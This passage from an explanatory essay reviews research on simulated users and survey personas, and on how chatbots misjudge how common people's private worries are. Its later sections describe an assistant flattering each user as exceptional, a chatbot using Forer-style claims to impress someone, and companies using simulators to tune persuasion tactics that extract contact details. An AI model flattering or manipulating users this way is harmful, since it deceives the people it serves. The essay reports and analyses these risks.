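where *D* is the remaining difference between the two series of scores once they have been stretched to line up, *L* is the difference in the number of turns and *T* is the length of the real conversation. If the real scores ran 2, 3, 5 and the simulated ones 2, 2, 3, 5, then *D* is 0, *L* is 1 and the term is exp(−1/3), or 0.72. The researchers cut this term to a fifth for simulated customers whose scores hardly changed.

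In the main test, annotators saw a real and a simulated conversation with the same customer profile, picked the one they thought was real, and noted what seemed artificial. The table shows their judgements alongside the customers' decisions.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | Imitation only | Full TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators picked the real customer | over 98% | over 98% | 61.8% | 49.5% |
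| No typos, fillers or other imperfections | 96.6% | 98.8% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| Too much information at once | 87.2% | 78.2% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Too cooperative | 81.0% | 85.8% | 30.4% | 27.2% |
| Gave contact details (real customers: 51.2%) | 40.8% | 79.7% | 12.2% | 50.5% |
| Same outcome as the real customer | 56.4% | 58.4% | 57.6% | 79.2% |

Training on imitation alone restored most of the typos, brevity and gradual disclosure in the simulated customers' messages. But these customers gave their contact details only 12.2% of the time, so a model can write like a person and still make quite different decisions. The decisions became realistic only after reinforcement learning.

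The larger models were only prompted, so the comparison doesn't show that a small model understands people better. But training data wasn't the whole advantage. HumanLM-8B, which was trained on the same conversations by a different method, matched the real outcome only 57.4% of the time. All the simulators also received a description of the customer's personality and initial needs, which Claude had inferred partly from the start of the same conversation. On financial customer service conversations, which it wasn't trained on, TRACER beat the strongest rivals by 8.4 percentage points in predicting whether the problem was resolved. Chen and colleagues haven't tested it on open-ended social conversation, which is closer to the employee's case.

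*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) presents UserLM-2.0, another trained simulator. Real users revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, while GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed much more when they played the user. UserLM-2.0 came closest to the real pattern. The paper also reports that training on real users makes simulators drift off task. In most of the fine-tuned simulators, 18.6–50.5% of turns contributed nothing to the task, compared with 6.9% for people.

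Realistic user simulators can improve the assistants trained with them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained with a role-playing model did no better than the original, winning 50.6% of comparisons. One trained with a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat won 58.1%. In a separate automated test, using a larger simulator helped only when it was fine-tuned.

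People's preferences are a doubtful measure of whether a model has a truer picture of inner life, since participants in the research by Cheng, Lee and colleagues rated sycophantic replies more highly. Suh and colleagues didn't measure whether their assistant praised users less or judged them more accurately. An assistant could learn from realistic users to ask better questions and still tell each of them that they are exceptional.

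### Correcting the model when it answers

A developer can also put the missing base rate in the prompt without changing the training. A chatbot might receive a table showing how common various worries are, or look up a survey before it comments on a worry. But the model may not use the figure, as GPT-4's answers about glubbing suggest.

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents and had the models answer political questions as those people. Across three models and three surveys, the simulated answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's answers. The researchers then adjusted the simulated answers so that the overall percentages on each question matched the real ones. On one survey, the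 correlations were still 1.54 times as strong as among real people for a Qwen model and 2.43 times as strong for a Gemma model.

A model can therefore have the right base rate for every opinion and still treat a person with an ordinary mixture of them as peculiar. Bang and colleagues reduced this problem by giving each simulated person a level of interest in politics, some personal values and a few stable disagreements with their party. With Qwen, this lowered the correlations on that survey to 1.10 times the human level, and the simulated people answered repeated questions almost as consistently as real people. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the improvement was only partial. Nobody has shown that this approach would work for private worries, where the ordinary mixtures are unknown.

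One untested proposal is to ask a model to name its comparison group. Before calling the employee unusually self-aware, the model would have to give the population it meant, the percentage of that population who would say the same thing, and the source of that percentage. "Most people" would then become "most employees", a claim that a survey could check. The risk is that the model would make up a percentage to support a compliment it was already going to generate.

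Developers could also train models not to say that an experience is rare unless the user asks or a decision depends on it. This too seems to be untested. It wouldn't correct the model's wrong picture of other people, but it would at least keep the model from passing that picture on to users unprompted. An absolute ban would do harm in some cases, such as when a symptom is uncommon enough to need a doctor. A fair test would use both common and rare remarks, with frequencies known from surveys, and count the false claims of rarity and the true ones that the model failed to make. The second count is needed because a model could avoid all false claims of rarity by never calling anything rare.

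### Who else could use a truer picture?

Someone who knows what people privately think can also exploit it. In a classroom experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students what he said were individual personality descriptions. They had all received the same text, which said, among other things, that they were insecure inside, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. A chatbot with accurate information about how common self-doubt is could reassure the employee that many people share hers. It could also claim to sense a doubt she hides from everyone, which might well impress her.

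Chen and colleagues used TRACER to rank seven assistants by how often each got simulated customers to hand over contact details, for businesses that included healthcare and legal advice. When people played the customers, the ranking was nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.955. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest-quality replies but was not the most successful at getting the details. A company could therefore test persuasion tactics on simulated customers and choose whatever works, whether or not it serves the real ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a simulator could help people develop manipulative or deceptive tactics.

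This objection is stronger against some remedies than others. A survey figure for how many employees fear being found out identifies nobody, and the employee benefits from knowing it. A year of her conversations, or a simulator tuned to people with her profile, is much more useful to a seller. Limiting what general-purpose assistants learn about ordinary people would do little to protect her, because a company can train a simulator on its own customer records, as the TRACER team did with a 7-billion-parameter model and about 8,000 conversations.
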